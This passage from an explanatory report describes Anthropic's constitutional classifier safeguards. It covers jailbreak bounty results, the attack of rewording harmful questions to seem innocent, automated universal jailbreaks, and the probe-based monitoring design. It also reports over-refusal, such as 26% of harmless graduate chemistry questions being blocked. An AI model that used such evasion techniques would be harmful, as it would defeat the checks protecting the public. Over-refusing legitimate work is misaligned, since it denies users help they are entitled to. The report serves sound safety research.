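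To test an early version, Anthropic invited 405 people to find a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a restricted field. About 183 took part actively, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total. They submitted 113 reports, but none described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, this version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, so the company could not have used it.

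One of the two most successful strategies was to reword harmful questions to seem innocent. Sharma and colleagues think many of the resulting answers scored higher than their usefulness justified, because the grading method rewarded general technical detail. They also sent a sample of the participants' prompts to a model with no refusal training, and only about 16% produced answers that counted as successes. They suggest that participants had often changed the meaning of the question to get past the safeguards. Ordinary refusal training lowered the success rate only to about 14%, while adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%.

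The researchers then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. It blocked 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone, and added 23.7% to computing costs. Refusals rose by only 0.38 percentage points on general traffic, but by much more on some kinds of chemistry.

| Harmless material | Mistakenly blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Chemistry questions from chatbot users | 3.4%, in addition to the model's own refusals |
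| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test | 1.5% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level test | 26.05% |

Advanced technical language made these classifiers more likely to block a harmless question. Sharma and colleagues attribute the high rate of such mistakes on GPQA to the classifiers' limited understanding of chemistry. As evidence, they report that larger classifiers generally made fewer of them at the same level of protection.

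The training rules may also have contributed. The list of permitted subjects includes high-school chemistry, so the training data contained examples of simple chemistry marked as harmless. The classifier that checks messages is also instructed to flag text so heavily disguised that it makes no sense. A small classifier may mistake unfamiliar chemistry for such text and block it.

### Checking the whole exchange

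*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to this system, which uses the exchange classifier described earlier to read message and reply together. This should help with technical terms as well as code words, because a detailed reply usually contains more clues to its subject than a short question does.

To save computing time, a simple classifier of the main model's activations, called a *probe*, first checks all exchanges and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The final score combines the results of both.

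A probe can use the main model's knowledge of a technical term, which a small separate classifier may lack. But a probe may still rely on surface cues, as Wang and colleagues' classifiers did. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, the probe and the larger classifier made different mistakes, and the two together missed fewer attacks than either alone.

The table compares four versions. A jailbreak counts as "high-risk" if it got answers to more than five of the eight test questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

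| Version | Added computing cost (older system = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, with separate checks on message and reply | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

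The clearest improvement is the reduction in computation. The evidence for better protection is weaker because the testers found so few high-risk jailbreaks. They found one in about 198,000 attempts on the final version. At the older system's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Across the three newer versions, they found 8 in about 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the older rate. Chance is unlikely to explain that difference, but the testers' questions and rewards also changed between versions.

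No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and considerable effort. One group's failure to find a jailbreak therefore does not show that a system will resist everyone.

Attackers who heavily disguise a request also get less accurate answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested two methods of disguise on harmless science questions, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. Ordinary technical vocabulary probably reduces accuracy less, because models are trained on a great deal of scientific writing and can answer in the same style.

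Cunningham and colleagues emphasise that refusals fell from 0.38% in the earlier paper to 0.05%. But their own version of the older system refused only 0.073%, so much of the fall did not come from the new design. The final version also refused slightly more traffic than the two versions before it, in exchange for using much less compute.

Specialists could also face a high refusal rate despite the low average. If people working in the restricted fields sent 0.2% of all messages and received every refusal, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean the system refused a quarter of their messages. Cunningham and colleagues report that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, but they give no figure. Their traffic data come from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, and Anthropic has since released several models with different safeguards.

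### Checking who is asking

Some requests are acceptable from one person but not from another, and better classifiers cannot settle these cases. *Verified access* addresses them by placing fewer restrictions on the accounts of approved users. Before approving an account, a provider might check a scientist's employer or ask a security firm to show that it has permission to test a network.

Staff accounts could reduce the school chatbot's errors. Once pupils have learned to use professional terms, a filter that checks only the text must be wrong about half of the requests that contain them. Suppose the chatbot instead gives full solutions only to staff accounts, and pupils with borrowed passwords send 2% of the requests from those accounts. The chatbot then makes a mistake on 2% of the requests from staff accounts, whatever their wording.

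Anthropic runs programmes of this kind. A login is harder to imitate than a professional style and more reliable than a claim in the message. A verified account could have given the provider a better reason to trust the students in the cyber-defence competition than their own statements did.

Checking credentials makes access harder for legitimate users who lack the right documents. A student, an independent researcher or a scientist in a country with few recognised institutions may have a good reason to ask but no easy way to prove it. Checks also take time and require people to give up some privacy. An approved user may still misuse the access or lose control of the account, so a provider still needs limits on what the model will tell anyone.
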